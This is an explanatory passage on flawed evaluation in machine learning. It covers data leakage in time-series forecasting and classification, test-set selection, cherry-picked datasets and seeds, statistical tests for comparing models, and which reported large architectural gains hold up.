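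A reader with access to the data can check for this leak by adding one observation and repeating the decomposition. *Comparative study of rainfall prediction based on different decomposition methods of VMD* did this with monthly rainfall in Huai'an, China, decomposing the first 227 months and then the first 228 with the same settings. Adding month 228 changed the first component's values for the earlier months. Using the longer decomposition to forecast month 228 would therefore have leaked information about that month's rainfall to the model.

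The remedy is to decompose only the data available at the time of the forecast. *VMDNet* (2025) decomposes each input window separately, so later values can't affect it. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) decomposes the segment that ends at the forecast date and takes the frequency boundaries and the scaling from the training data. Both approaches take more computation than a single decomposition. They also make the components least reliable at the end of the window, where the method has no later values to use and the forecaster needs the components most.

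### Copies of test cases in the training data

A model can also do well on a test case because it saw a copy of it, with the answer, in training. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, audited the UCR archive, 128 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for classifying time series. In 17 of them, at least one test series is identical to a training series. These duplicates make up 37% of the test set in PowerCons, 16% in Crop and 13% in Worms.

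Suppose a classifier recognizes every copy of a training series in the PowerCons test data, the copies have the right labels, and it gets 80% of the new series right. Since copies make up 37% of the test data, its reported accuracy would be 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.80, or about 87%. A method that looks up the most similar training series gets the full increase, while one that learns a smoother rule may get only part of it. Swelam and colleagues removed the duplicates from the training data for MiniRocket, a fast classifier, and found that its accuracy fell on several of the datasets.

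A program can easily find exact copies, but related cases are harder to find. In another 24 datasets, the split handles shared subjects or recording sessions wrongly. In one dataset, the task is to identify which hand movement a person is making, but the same five people appear in both the training and test sets, so the score doesn't measure how well a method works on new people. If the task is to recognize a known person, the same people have to appear in both sets, but the test recordings should come from a different session. For 65 datasets, the archive lacks the information needed to check the split, so the true number of faulty splits may be higher.

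In forecasting, overlapping windows are near-copies of each other, since neighbours share nearly all their target values. If someone builds all the windows first and then randomly assigns 80% of them to training, a typical test window has a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A model that has memorized that neighbour can reproduce nearly all of the test window's target values. The standard forecasting datasets avoid this by splitting chronologically. A test window may still use the last training values as inputs, since a real forecaster would have them too.

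*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) measured these effects for an LSTM on 1,462 days of temperatures. After 50 passes through the training data, the root mean squared error was 1.63 with a random 80/20 split and 1.78 with a chronological one. Some of that 8% difference may come from the choice of test days, because the chronological test covers only the end of the series.

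They also compared building the windows before and after the split, keeping the data in order. With a simple split into two or three parts, building them first usually lowered the error by less than 5%. In 10-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data is used once for testing while the rest is used for training, it lowered the error by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30. Training windows that start inside the test part and end after it contain test values, which can't happen when the test part comes last. But fewer than 30 of the roughly 1,300 training windows in each fold cross a boundary, so a 20.5% drop is surprisingly large. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain some of it, and the study covers only one small dataset and one model.

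To test for this kind of leak, one can split the data again by time, person or session and retrain every model with all other settings unchanged. A model's advantage should shrink if it depended on copies shared between the training and test data.

### Choosing on the test set

Information from the test data can leak through the researcher's decisions even when the training data contain no test examples. Training a network produces a slightly different model after each pass through the data. If the researcher keeps the one with the highest test accuracy, that choice uses the test labels, even though the network never trains on them.

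Choosing the version with the best test score inflates the result more when the test set is small. On a two-class test with 180 series, a classifier that guesses at random scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The best of 20 independent guessers would score about 57% on average. Successive versions of one network resemble each other, so chance raises the best score among 20 of them by less, but searching over many settings raises it further. Unlike a gain from tuning on validation data, a gain from this kind of selection disappears on new data.

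Information from the test data can easily leak in experiments on the UEA archive, the standard collection of multivariate series for classification, because its datasets come with training and test sets but no validation set. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) lists ten of these datasets. One has only 120 training series and 320 test series, so setting aside a fifth of the training set for validation would leave 96 series for training.

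Some published benchmarks on this archive use the test set for model selection. *RTSM* (Tenzing, Tegon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark for MambaSL, a 2026 classifier, uses the official test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Most of the deep learning models in that benchmark run on TSLib or on adapted official code. Tenzing and colleagues evaluated their own model, RTSM, both this way and with a proper validation set. They also evaluated MambaSL and 15 other models the second way. These are the average accuracies over all 30 datasets.

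| Model | Selected on the test set | Selected on a validation set |
|---|---|---|
| RTSM | 80.82% | 72.81% |
| MambaSL | 79.82% | 71.21% |

Both models scored about 8 points lower with a validation set, partly because settings were no longer selected on the test set and partly because the validation set took a fifth of the training data. RTSM stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 1.0 points to 1.6, so the leak raised both scores much more than it changed the gap between them. Comparing scores across the two columns would be misleading. If a paper copied RTSM's validated score of 72.81% as its baseline and selected a new classifier's settings on the test set, the classifier could appear 8 points better without being any better.

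Test data can also leak through the threshold used in anomaly detection. A detector scores each time step and raises an alarm when the score passes this threshold. FITS points out that earlier detectors, including Anomaly Transformer, calculate the threshold from the test set. In real use, the scores for the whole test period aren't available when the first alarm is due. FITS sets its own threshold on validation data, but it still compares its results with the other detectors' published results, which it acknowledges may contain leaked information.

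A reviewer can usually tell whether the test set influenced model selection by finding the line of code that loads the data for early stopping. It did if that line loads the test set, or if the code reports the best test score over all training epochs.

### Test series in the pretraining data

Pretrained forecasters learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. This is called zero-shot forecasting, and it tests generalization only if the test series are new to the model. In *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the datasets behind 22 such models. They found no sign of leakage within any single model's own evaluation. However, test data can leak when several models are compared, because one team's test set is often part of another team's training set. Only 6%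 of the datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models.

A dataset's name is a poor guide to its contents. The Electricity dataset also appears as "ECL" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014". The name "Solar" is more ambiguous. The pretraining data for Chronos, a well-known forecasting model, includes solar power from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval, a popular benchmark, uses solar power from Alabama alone, at intervals from ten minutes to a week. For two other models, TiRex and Toto, the teams left Solar out as a precaution. The TiRex team said it was hard to tell whether the data were the same.

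Meyer and colleagues also describe a less direct kind of overlap, in which the training data contain a different series from the same period as the test. If both series respond to the same events, the training series contains information about the test values. They cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which two models forecast metro use in Madrid over the same test period. Neither model had trained on metro data from that period, but one had trained on bus, road and train data from it. That model's mean absolute error was 43% lower, at 248 against 439.

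The series in that experiment were all closely related. In a more realistic test, Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small Transformer on 484 series, of which only seven were stock indices, from countries including Germany and Japan. The stock data ended in December 2019 for one version and in December 2020 for the other. Neither version was trained on the American S&P 500 index, which both then forecast through the Covid crash of 2020. Up to 1 May, the version trained on data from the crash in other countries had a mean absolute error of 190, against 217 for the other, and it did better with eight of ten seeds. After 1 May, the two were equally accurate.

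The 12% gap is about 2.6 times its standard error across the seeds, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't fully explain it. But the experiment covers a single event, chosen because it affected all the markets at once. The effect could be much smaller in quieter periods, and Meyer and colleagues say its size in real pretrained models is largely unknown.

Removing copies of the test series from the training data can't fix this second problem. Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data recorded after the training data of every compared model ends. This rules out both kinds of overlap, and it is easy to check if the developers publish those end dates. A benchmark then has to keep collecting new data, because each new model can train on the old test set.

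### When leakage changes the ranking

Leakage distorts a comparison most when it affects only the new model, because the whole benefit of the leak then appears as a gain over the baseline. This happens when a hybrid with leaked components is compared with a plain LSTM, or when a pretrained model that has seen the test series is compared with one trained from scratch.

If all the models have the same leak, its effect on the gain depends on how much it lowers each model's error. For example, if a baseline has an error of 1.00 without the leak and a new model has 0.95, the gain is 5%. If the leak halves both errors, the gain is still 5%. If it lowers both by 0.50, the errors become 0.50 and 0.45, and the gain doubles to 10%.

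Models can also differ in how well they extract the leaked information. In the humidity experiment by Jiang and colleagues, without decomposition, the Transformer had a slightly lower error than the LSTM (8.12 against 8.31). When both received the same leaked EMD components, the LSTM's error was 0.63 and the Transformer's was 1.23. A paper could use identical inputs and test windows for both models and report a 49% lower error for the LSTM, but the result would only show which network was better at recovering the future from the components.

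Detection of network attacks shows a similar difference between architectures, although the split turned out not to be the cause. CIC-IDS2017 is a widely used dataset of 2.8 million network flows, which are statistical summaries of connections between computers. About 80% are harmless, so a program that never raises an alarm is right about 80% of the time. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started with 2.1 million flows from a corrected version of the dataset and removed 18% of them because they were exact duplicates or identical flows with conflicting labels. If a test flow has one exact copy, a random 80/20 split has an 80% chance of putting that copy in the training set.

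*Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (Moczkodan and Ragab, 2026) tested whether Transformers scored highly on these data because they recognized sequences of events. Two earlier Transformer papers had reported accuracies of 91% and 99%, but their models received only one flow at a time, so they had no sequence to recognize. Moczkodan and Ragab grouped flows between the same two computers into conversations and gave their sequence models up to 20 flows in order. They measured macro-F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, and gives each of the 13 classes equal weight, however rare it is.

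A random split can put windows from the same conversation in both the training and test sets. A stricter split keeps each conversation in one set, and it seemed to reveal a weakness in the Transformer that the random split had hidden.

| Model | Random split, original padding | Random split, masked padding | Split by conversation, masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
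| Random forest (last flow only) | 0.77 | – | 0.78 |

The Transformer's score fell between the first and last columns because the padding changed, not because it had memorized conversations. About 73% of the windows come from conversations too short to fill 20 places. The original version filled the empty places by repeating the last flow, while the version with the stricter split filled them with masked zeros. The middle column shows that changing the padding alone lowered the Transformer's score by 0.24, and changing the split then did not lower it further. The Transformer had been using the repeated flow as a cue, while the LSTM had hardly needed it.

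The averages may hide some leakage. The LSTM found 80% of the cases of one rare attack class in the first column and 22% in the last, though the padding and the split both changed between those columns. A split by time would have been the natural next check, but the people who recorded the data staged different attacks on different days, and only two of the 13 classes occur in the last fifth of the data.

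On the windows that needed no padding, where nine classes remained, the Transformer scored 0.89, the highest of the sequence models, and the LSTM scored 0.85, so the padding result doesn't show that Transformers are bad at this task either. Unlike the LSTM, the Transformer first processed each flow with a small convolutional network, so its sensitivity to padding may not come from attention alone.

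## What was left out of the results

Even if nothing has leaked and every baseline is well tuned, an author still chooses which results to report. When several models are about equally good, that choice alone can make one look better than the rest, even if every number in the paper is correct.

### Choosing the datasets

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets alone can improve how well a model appears to perform. They compared seven classical forecasting methods, such as seasonal repetition and exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight, and six neural networks, including Informer, the feed-forward model NHITS and the convolutional model TCN. The paper reports using 13 datasets, though its table lists 14. Most are monthly, quarterly or yearly series from forecasting competitions, but they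 also include ETTh1 and ETTh2.

One study ranked 13 forecasting methods on small groups of datasets and counted how many methods could come first on at least one group. With four datasets, six methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, seven could come first and twelve could reach the top three. Going from three datasets to six, the typical range in forecasting papers, cut the number of possible winners by about 40%, to about four.

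Informer ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet it could rank first on a selected group of five, and TCN could on a group of six. Across all the datasets, exponential smoothing and NHITS had the best median ranks, and exponential smoothing's rank varied less.

These percentages give the share of methods that a determined author could present as the best. They don't measure how often authors do this. They also reflect real differences between the methods. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, so if all the methods were equally good, nearly every one would come first for some choice, but seven never did. Roque and colleagues kept all 12 rivals in every comparison, and an author who also chose the rivals could present more methods as the best.

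### Removing one dataset, one horizon or one rival

Brigato and colleagues tested how leaving out results affects a comparison by removing parts of their own, in which all the models were equally tuned. Removing MotorImagery, a set of 64-channel brain recordings on which all the models make large errors, had the largest effect. The second column of averages below is calculated from their full results. TimeMixer is missing because its failed run on Exchange pushes its average above 2,400.

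| Model | Average MSE, 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 0.483 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.486 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.505 |
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.505 |

iTransformer leads TimeXer by 20% when MotorImagery is included, but by only 0.6% when it is left out. A reader who sees only the 20% figure would think that iTransformer is much better in general. Dropping the dataset would also be selective, because iTransformer's error there (1.69) is less than half of TimeXer's (3.65), and that may be a real strength on data of this kind.

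Brigato and colleagues also dropped one horizon at a time, and three different models came out on top. Their ETTh1 results show how this can happen. At horizon 96, DLinear is second of the five models with an MSE of 0.3703, practically level with TimeMixer's 0.3702, so a table that stopped there would make DLinear a joint winner. At horizon 720, DLinear is last, with an error 28% higher than PatchTST's.

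Merging results can change the winner even when none are left out. In the iTransformer paper, the model's share of wins is 33.3% if the four ETT datasets count separately and 71.4% if their average counts as one. Suppose another model wins on five of six other datasets and loses on all four ETT datasets. It wins five of ten comparisons (50%) if the ETT datasets count separately, and five of seven (71.4%) if they count as one. Merging them is defensible because they are closely related, but it becomes a problem when authors choose the grouping after seeing the results.

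Leaving out a competing model is an even simpler way to make a new one look best. Without iTransformer, TimeXer would rank first in the table above. The original TimeXer paper didn't compare against TimeMixer, although TimeMixer was available. Brigato and colleagues also point to N-BEATS, an older feed-forward model that papers on recent winning models tend to leave out, even though it placed in the top three of one large benchmark.

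Benchmarks can have the same gap as papers that propose a model. BasicTS+ recommends linear models for data without clear patterns, such as Exchange, but it based that advice on a comparison that left out PatchTST. When Brigato and colleagues ran both on Exchange at horizon 96, PatchTST beat DLinear with an error of 0.0953 against 0.0963. That difference is too small to support the opposite advice.

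### Metrics and lucky seeds

Brigato and colleagues published the mean and best MSE and MAE across their three seeds, so an author could choose among four summaries of the same runs. Below are the models with the best average rank over the 14 datasets under each summary.

| | Mean of three seeds | Best of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer (2.93 each) | PatchTST (2.71) |
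| MAE | iTransformer (2.86) | TimeMixer (2.64) |

The iTransformer win on MAE is doubtful. TimeMixer's average scores on Electricity are identical to its ETTm2 scores, probably because someone copied the wrong row. With plausible values, TimeMixer would lead on MAE under both summaries. The choice of summary can decide the winner because all the margins in the table are small.

Reporting the best seed favours the model that had more attempts. By the same arithmetic as for tuning trials, the best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. With the noise floor of 0.21 points from the 2026 language-model replication, that is a free gain of 0.24 or 0.32 points. The chance of a false win is high even when the gain is small. If two models are identical, the best of $n$ runs of one beats a single run of the other with probability

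$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

because the best of all $n+1$ runs is equally likely to be any of them. That is 83% for five runs and 91% for ten.

Giving both models the same number of runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because reporting the best of five favors models whose scores vary more between runs. Suppose model A averages 50.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and model B averages 49.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of five runs is about 50.2% for A and 50.4% for B, so B looks better despite its lower average.

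Failed runs make the gap between the average and the best seed much larger. TimeMixer's MSE on Exchange is 33,705 averaged over seeds but 1.40 for the best seed. On BeijingAir at horizon 96, PatchTST has a mean error of 1.667, more than three times DLinear's 0.529, but PatchTST's best run scored 0.518, slightly better than DLinear's best. The best run isn't meaningless, because someone who can train the model several times could use the validation data to discard bad runs. But readers need to know the bad runs happened, and with only three seeds, a paper can easily report all three results.

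### Plots that flatter

Many forecasting papers summarize their results in a radar plot, which has one axis per dataset and one closed line per model. Brigato and colleagues plotted the same errors at different scales and found that the choice of scale could exaggerate small differences between models or hide large ones. On Weather, for example, DLinear's average MSE is 0.244 and TimeXer's is 0.224, a gap of 8%. If the axis runs from 0.22 to 0.25, that gap covers two thirds of the axis.

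Papers also often plot an example forecast next to the true values. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto plotted three forecasts of oil temperature in ETTm2 from the same DLinear model, using the windows with the lowest error, the error closest to the average, and the highest error. The forecasts differ greatly in quality. At horizon 96, the standard test period of ETTm2 has more than 11,000 windows, so an author can find a few that make almost any model look good or a baseline look bad. Plotting the errors of all the windows avoids this selection. If there is room for only one example, the window closest to the average error is a fairer choice.

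### A search through 1,773 architectures

Automated architecture search can extend the problem of selecting lucky results from a handful of seeds to thousands of candidate architectures. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which language-model agents propose new architectures, write the code, train the models and study the results. The agents worked on linear attention, which uses a running memory of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The baseline was DeltaNet, an existing linear attention model.

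The system first trained 1,773 candidates with 20 million parameters each and scored them on 500 questions per benchmark. 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters.

The first round alone would prove little. If all the candidates were equally good and any two of them disagreed on a fifth of the questions, each candidate's average score over eight benchmarks would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The best of 1,773 scores would lie about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate would score 1.7 points above the mean through luck. Retraining the survivors corrects for this, because luck in the first run doesn't carry over to the second.

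Sceptical readers suspected from the start that the winners were similar models that had scored well by chance. Six of the benchmarks were not used in the search, so the final results allow a partial check. The table gives accuracy gains over DeltaNet in percentage points. Mamba2 is a state space model designed by people.

| Model | Eight search benchmarks | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
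| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Average of the five finalists | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet, the best finalist | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |

The abstract says that the best architecture's improvement is nearly three times Mamba2's, but this compares the best of five models with a single one. On average, the finalists improved on DeltaNet 1.6 times as much as Mamba2 did.

Xu and colleagues take the remaining gain of 0.29 as confirmation that the search didn't overfit its benchmarks. The gain did shrink by more than 60%, as it would if selection had inflated it. But Mamba2's gain disappeared, and the search never selected Mamba2, so some of the shrinkage must have another cause, perhaps a DeltaNet run that did unusually badly on the first eight benchmarks. The new benchmarks also measure small gains imprecisely. Scores on one of them, QA4MRE, are all multiples of 1/120, so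 it seems to have 120 questions, and a single answer moves a model's six-benchmark average by 0.14 points.

The perplexities are better evidence of an improvement. All five finalists had 2% to 7% lower perplexity than DeltaNet on Wikipedia text. However, the system stopped candidates for slowness only if they trained at less than half the baseline's speed, so part of the improvement may come from extra computation. The gain is probably real but small, well short of what "105 state-of-the-art architectures" suggests.

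Two of the paper's other arguments are weak because the same results could appear without any real improvement. Xu and colleagues observe that the number of discoveries grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, and conclude that more compute brings more breakthroughs, but a constant rate of false positives would also give a straight line. They also repeated a shorter search twice and got similar curves for the best score so far, but that curve rises in any search, even one among identical candidates whose scores differ only by chance.

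It isn't clear how the five finalists were picked. Xu and colleagues call them the top five, while *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 winners, describes five representative architectures with diverse designs. If they were picked for having the top scores, we should expect luck to have raised those scores more.

The newer search in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reduces both problems. It uses 16 AI researchers and only 80 iterations, and gives fewer training tokens to architectures that need more compute. By chance alone, the best of 80 equally good candidates would score about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.4 for the best of 1,773. Chance can still raise the top score considerably, so the evidence has to come from retraining the chosen model, which the team did at 1.3 billion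 parameters.

### Testing whether anyone won

A statistical test can show whether a ranking is more lopsided than chance would make it. Demšar, in the 2006 guide *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Friedman test for comparing several models. It ranks the models on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages the ranks. With $N$ datasets, $k$ models and average ranks $R_j$, the statistic is

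$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

If all the models are equally good, their average ranks should be close together and the statistic should be small.

Brigato and colleagues built a new model, iPatch, and added it to their five models to show how misleading an average rank can be. iPatch divides each series into cycles, then applies attention across variables, as iTransformer does, and then across cycles, much as PatchTST does across segments.

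| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeMixer | TimeXer | iPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 3.71 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.43 | 3.07 |
| Average MSE | 0.797 | 0.738 | 0.570 | 2,408 | 0.712 | 0.604 |

iPatch has the best average rank and the second-best MSE, which in many papers would be enough for a claim to the state of the art. (iTransformer has the best MSE and one of the two worst ranks.) For $N=14$ and $k=6$, the factor in front of the bracket is 4. The squared ranks add up to 73.79, and the term subtracted from them is 73.5, so the statistic is 4 × 0.286, or 1.14. It would have to exceed 11.07 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.95, which means that six equally good models would produce ranks at least this uneven 95% of the time.

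A significant Friedman test wouldn't prove that the top model is the best, only that the models aren't all equal. In *EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting epidemics, the test rejected equality at every horizon. A follow-up test then found that the pretrained forecasters were better than the other models but couldn't tell them apart from each other. The usual follow-up in Demšar's guide, the Nemenyi test, requires two average ranks to differ by

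$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is 2.85 for six models at the 5% level. With 14 datasets the required gap is 2.0 ranks. The gap between iPatch and the lowest-ranked models is 0.64.

*Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) questions follow-up tests of this kind. One problem is that the gap between two models' average ranks depends on which other models are in the table. In the iPatch results, for example, if we remove iTransformer and rank the rest again, iPatch and TimeXer tie for first place with an average rank of 2.86, although their head-to-head record is still seven wins each.

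For two models, the sign test (the coin-flip comparison of wins from the section on tuning) avoids this difficulty. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, and Brigato and colleagues report this as significant, with a p-value of 0.05. The exact probability of 11 or more wins is

$$P(X\ge 11)=\frac{364+91+14+1}{2^{14}}=\frac{470}{16384}\approx 0.029.$$

That is the one-sided p-value. If either model could have turned out better, the p-value doubles to 0.057, which is above 0.05. The discrepancy probably comes from Demšar's table of critical values, which lists 11 wins out of 14 as enough. Its entries match a normal approximation, which puts the threshold at $7+1.96\sqrt{14}/2=10.7$ wins instead of the exact 12.

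Brigato and colleagues tested all 15 pairs of the six models. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value of 0.057 by 15, which gives 0.86. One can argue that no correction is needed because iPatch is an upgrade of iTransformer, so this was the only comparison of interest. In that case even the one-sided test may be fair, but only if Brigato and colleagues chose it before seeing the results.

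The sign test ignores the sizes of the wins and losses. Eight of iPatch's 11 wins were by less than 2%. Its three losses were by 5% on Electricity, 12% on Exchange and 26% on MotorImagery. Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks for each side. Applied to the published averages, it gives 37 for iPatch's losses and 68 for its wins. The smaller sum would have to be 21 or less for the difference to be significant. So the claim that iPatch outperforms iTransformer isn't well supported either, though Brigato and colleagues offer it as an example of a well-supported claim.

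### When a narrow selection is fair

Some models are designed for one kind of data, and their developers can reasonably object to testing them on every kind. Croston's method, one of the 13 in the study by Roque and colleagues, is for products that sell only occasionally. It can still be useful for spare parts even if it forecasts transformer oil temperature poorly. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto similarly argue that researchers should judge models by the needs of a domain. An operator who monitors electricity load may care more about stability when conditions change than about the lowest MSE on an ETT dataset.

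Brigato and colleagues accept that a model may excel in a narrow setting, but reply that this doesn't make it the best in general. A claim of success is compatible with their view as long as it is as narrow as its evidence. Results on several hospital datasets can support "best on hospital admissions", but not "state of the art in forecasting".

The author also has to explain what makes the chosen data suitable, using properties that others can measure. A common explanation is that models such as iTransformer, which mix information across variables, do better when the variables are similar. Brigato and colleagues tested this at horizon 96 by measuring how much of each dataset's variation a single common component explains. The share ranged from 31% to 100%, but iTransformer did not improve relative to PatchTST as it rose. The test is rough, since two of the datasets have only one variable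 and so reach 100% automatically. The earlier comparison on simulated chaotic systems did find an advantage for models that mix variables, using a measure of how well one variable's past predicts another, so "similar variables" may be the wrong description of where these models work.

To claim fairly that a model is better under a particular condition, an author should therefore state that condition before the final tests, include the strongest existing specialist model among the baselines, and list every dataset they tried. They should also report some results from outside the intended domain. Poor results there don't weaken the claim, and they help readers see where not to use the model.

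## Large gains that hold up

Some large gains are real, including the Transformer's in 2017. Gains that hold up usually have a cause that others can check. Either the older model can't do the task at all, the advantage grows with the size of the training run, or the new model does the same work with less time or memory.

### Tasks the baseline can't do

Some synthetic tasks isolate one ability so completely that a model scores either close to 100% or no better than chance. In state-tracking tasks, the model reads a series of changes and must output the resulting state. The simplest is parity, where the model reads a string of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones is odd, so guessing scores 50%.

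A recurrent model can solve parity with a single number $h$ as its state. It starts at 1 and follows the rule

$$h_n=a(u_n)\,h_{n-1},\qquad a(0)=1,\quad a(1)=-1.$$

Each 1 in the input flips the sign of the state. After the input 1, 0, 1, 1 the state is −1, which means the number of 1s is odd. The usual versions of Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, two popular linear recurrent designs, allow only positive multipliers, so their state can shrink but never change sign. Such a model could count the 1s instead, but it would then have to tell odd numbers from even ones as the count grows, and with limited precision it fails once the string is long enough. *M²RNN* (2026) credits the proof of this limit to *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), which also found the remedy of allowing multipliers down to −1.

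A harder task uses five objects in a row. Each token stands for one of the 120 ways to rearrange them, and the model has to report the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. A random guess is right one time in 120. The order of the rearrangements matters. With three objects, for example, swapping the first two and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. A recurrence that multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor (a diagonal matrix) can't capture this directly, because the product of the factors is the same in any order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) used circuit complexity theory to show that stacking a fixed number of such layers doesn't solve the problem for inputs of every length, assuming that two standard classes of circuits differ. A single layer learned the task when each input could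 select a full matrix instead.

*M²RNN* reports that Mamba-1 also solved the five-object task once it could use negative multipliers. This is hard to reconcile with the limit the same paper describes, since Mamba-1's matrix is diagonal. The result is more believable for models that build their matrix from reflections. One reflection can swap two objects, and any rearrangement of $k$ objects takes at most $k-1$ swaps, so four reflections per token are enough for five objects.

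### Inability or failed training

A model can score at chance on a task it is capable of learning. Pretraining removed most of the Transformer's deficit on Long Range Arena, so most of that deficit came from training. The best evidence that a model can't do a task is a proof together with an experiment that removes only the restriction named in the proof. For example, allowing negative multipliers adds no parameters, and the data and optimizer can stay the same. If the score then jumps from chance to nearly perfect, poor tuning is unlikely to explain the earlier score.

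One can also set the weights by hand, as in the parity rule above. If the hand-built model works and the trained one doesn't, the architecture can solve the task and the training failed. Testing different input lengths also helps, because a model with a structural limit can often solve short inputs but should fail on longer ones, at roughly the length the theory predicts.

Even a capable model can fail on long inputs. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* included a model with a full learned matrix for every token, which can represent any rearrangement exactly. But its accuracy sometimes fell quickly beyond a certain length, probably because the learned matrices slightly shrank or stretched the state at each step, and these changes compound.

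A gain of this kind supports only a narrow claim. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the rearrangement task into traces of a program that transforms variables and occasionally prints them. Linear recurrent models capable of state tracking still did very well and Transformers still failed, so the advantage doesn't depend on the original task's artificial format. But when the model couldn't fully observe every action, linear recurrent models could do worse than non-linear ones. None of these results implies lower perplexity on ordinary text.

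Transformers have a structural advantage of their own on exact recall. A recurrent layer with a fixed state of 1 MiB, about the size in Olmo Hybrid, holds 8.4 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, so the layer can't reproduce more than about 505,000 random tokens, however it is trained. A Transformer doesn't have this limit because its memory grows with the text.

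### Gains that grow with scale

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the main recurrent network before it, is probably the largest gain in language modelling that has held up. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, tuning the learning rate for both.

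The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted curves give a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The same team also built a "retro" Transformer with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its disadvantage against a modern Transformer stayed about the same at every size, which is consistent with the small gains that controlled replications found for most changes to the Transformer.

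The difference lies in the slopes of the scaling curves. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the old model and $C^{-\beta}$ for the new one, where $C$ is compute. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain of

$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If the baseline and the new model have the same scaling exponent, the compute gain is constant. With hypothetical exponents of 0.06 for the baseline and 0.09 for the new model, the gain grows as the cube root of the baseline's training compute, so it becomes ten times larger when that compute increases a thousandfold.

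These gains would also be large in perplexity. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and estimated an irreducible loss of 1.9. With the compute the LSTM needs to reach a loss of 4.4, the Transformer would reach about 3.7, which is roughly half the perplexity. No change in the 2021 replication came close to that gain at equal size and computation. So a very large gain at equal compute is possible, but this one came from replacing the whole architecture.

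Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM when they extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move to Transformers, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else they counted. The extrapolation is long, from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, and the exact factors are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. That the gain from Transformers is large is much more certain than the figure of 352, because the estimates in two earlier studies they cite were 60 and 20 to 50 for compute levels around those of 2017.

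In the same study, multiplying the gains of the individual improvements predicted a total gain of 21.7x at small scale, but the combined improvements gave only 7.9x, so gains from separate papers don't simply multiply. The choice of baseline can also create apparent progress. If a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer (one that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks) with more compute every year, the model's efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

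### The same quality for less time or memory

Large efficiency gains are easier to believe than large accuracy gains, because one can often calculate them from the design. For example, the memory figures from Olmo Hybrid's close comparison with a Transformer imply that four layers of full attention need 512 MiB for a context of 32,768 tokens. Three recurrent layers and one attention layer need 131 MiB, or 74% less. But memory savings, like accuracy gains, depend on the baseline. If the Transformer already limits three of its four layers to the previous 4,096 tokens, it needs only 176 MiB, and the saving falls to 26%.

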